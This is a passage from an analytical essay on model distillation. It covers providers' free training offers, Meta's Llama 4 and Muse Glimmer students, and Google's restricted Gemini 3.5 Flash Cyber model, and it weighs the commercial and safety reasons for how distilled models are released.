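OpenAI's launch offer fits this well. Until the end of October 2024, it gave developers 2 million free training tokens a day on GPT-4o mini. At 510 tokens per ticket and three passes through the data, that covers about 1,300 tickets a day, so the support desk could have trained on all 5,000 tickets within four days at no charge. OpenAI also stored completions for free. Through the end of the year, it offered up to seven free test runs a week to customers who shared their tests, which it planned to use to improve its own models. It then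 charged its standard prices for running the student, so giving away training makes commercial sense if customers stay and pay for use.

The Gemini service also fits the price-tier explanation. Google Cloud recommends it to customers who need the reasoning of a Pro model within the budget or response time of a Flash model. But Google could serve many of those customers with ordinary Flash models and no training, so price tiers better explain why a company sells small models than why it sells distillation.

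Other facts fit less well. OpenAI would have had a good reason to keep its fine-tuning service open if customers' dependence on the platform had been worth much to it. Amazon has not kept its list of teacher models up to date, and Google's open-model service lets customers take their student models elsewhere. Google still earns money from training the students and from GLM 5.2's answers, but it cannot count on hosting the students afterward. Dependence on one platform was probably part of the plan in 2024, but for OpenAI it turned out not to be worth the cost of maintaining the service.

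The commercial explanation is compatible with the others, since a company could follow the in-house scheme for profit. It also helps explain why the services don't really review tasks. A provider needs to know how much its customers use and how much they would pay in order to set prices, but it has little reason to ask what their student models are for, beyond enforcing its usage policies.

### How laboratories distill their own models

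AI developers also distill models for themselves, and most of these models are general. In April 2025 Meta released two models for download, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, and credited their quality to a larger teacher model, Llama 4 Behemoth. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters, compared with 400 billion for Maverick and 109 billion for Scout. Meta was still training Behemoth at the time and had not released it, so customers could use the students but not the teacher, as the in-house scheme requires.

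Both students were the opposite of what the scheme requires. Meta called them general-purpose models and promoted Maverick for chat, image understanding and creative writing, and anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights.

Meta's method explains why these students came out general. For Maverick, it used a loss that combines the teacher's probabilities (soft targets) with the actual next token in the text (hard targets) and changes the balance between them during training. Meta gives no formula, but the simplest loss of this kind is

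L = λ_t · L_soft + (1 − λ_t) · L_hard

where λ_t is the weight on the teacher's probabilities at step t. Running a model of Behemoth's size just to produce these probabilities would have been very expensive. Meta got most of them while it was training Behemoth anyway, and ran the model separately only for data it added later.

Much of this resembles a customer's distillation job, but the text covers far more subjects. The support desk's data consists of tickets, while the training mixture for Llama 4 had more than 30 trillion tokens in 200 languages. Under the service's limits, a Gemini distillation job would produce at most 6 billion tokens of teacher output, one five-thousandth as much. Whether distillation produces a specialist or a smaller generalist depends largely on the data and on the student's earlier training.

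Asked on the podcast Latent Space whether Google was keeping its largest tier, Ultra, in-house as a teacher, Dean said that some of Google's models are internal and not necessarily meant for release, and that Google can also distill its Pro models into Flash. He did not say which Flash models, if any, were distilled from an unreleased model. Google aims for each new Flash to match or beat the previous generation's Pro, so it intends its distilled models to have broad abilities.

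Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, reported that by September 2026 Google had released four of its small Flash models in 106 days while repeatedly delaying its newest large model, Pro. If the unreleased Pro taught any of those Flash models, this would be another case of a provider releasing general models distilled from a teacher it withheld, but Shao's report does not establish that.

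### A general student that anyone can run

The clearest documented case from 2026 is Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from its larger model Muse Spark and released in August. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* describes a model of about 30 billion parameters for "autonomous agentic tasks on consumer hardware". It writes code, uses other software and reads images, and it was trained on data in more than 100 languages. It scored 94.7% on the AIME 2026 mathematics test and 76.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Compressed to about 17 gigabytes, it fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and needs no network connection.

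Meta built Glimmer for agents. An agent that can plan, recover from its mistakes and operate other programs is close to the general agent that Drexler hoped AI services would make unnecessary, though a business could call Glimmer specialised because of its intended use. Meta also released it under Apache 2.0, a licence that places few limits on what people do with the model.

Meta apparently doesn't withhold the teacher model either, since its *Llama 4* page for developers lists Muse Spark alongside a model API. Glimmer still widens access more than any hosted student model does, because someone barred from Meta's API can run Glimmer at home, retrain it and remove its refusals.

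Meta examined the risks before releasing Glimmer. In tests of biology and chemistry knowledge, Glimmer did no better overall than Gemma 4 31B, a similar model that people could already download. For cyberattacks and loss of control, Meta inferred that the risk was moderate or lower because Glimmer is broadly weaker than Muse Spark 1.0, which had received that rating. The inference is reasonable as far as ability goes, but it doesn't account for the fact that Meta can cut off someone who misuses Muse Spark through its API and cannot recall a copy of Glimmer.

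### A narrow model that Google restricted

In July 2026, Google produced a specialist model and treated it in the opposite way from the in-house scheme. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a model that helps defenders find, confirm and fix software security flaws. Google tuned it from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model already on sale, and has not described it as a distilled student.

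Google gave its specialist model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, first to governments and trusted partners, who could use it only through CodeMender, Google's tool for repairing code. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* found no separate API, no published criteria for choosing partners and no date for a general release. Google was already running the model on the code for Chrome, Android and YouTube.

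In this case, Google chose the task, limited who could use the resulting model and kept it behind a narrow interface. Commercial distillation lacks these controls. Google applied them because a model that is better at finding security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and narrowing the model's purpose did not remove that risk. Google continued to sell the general model it came from to everyone else.
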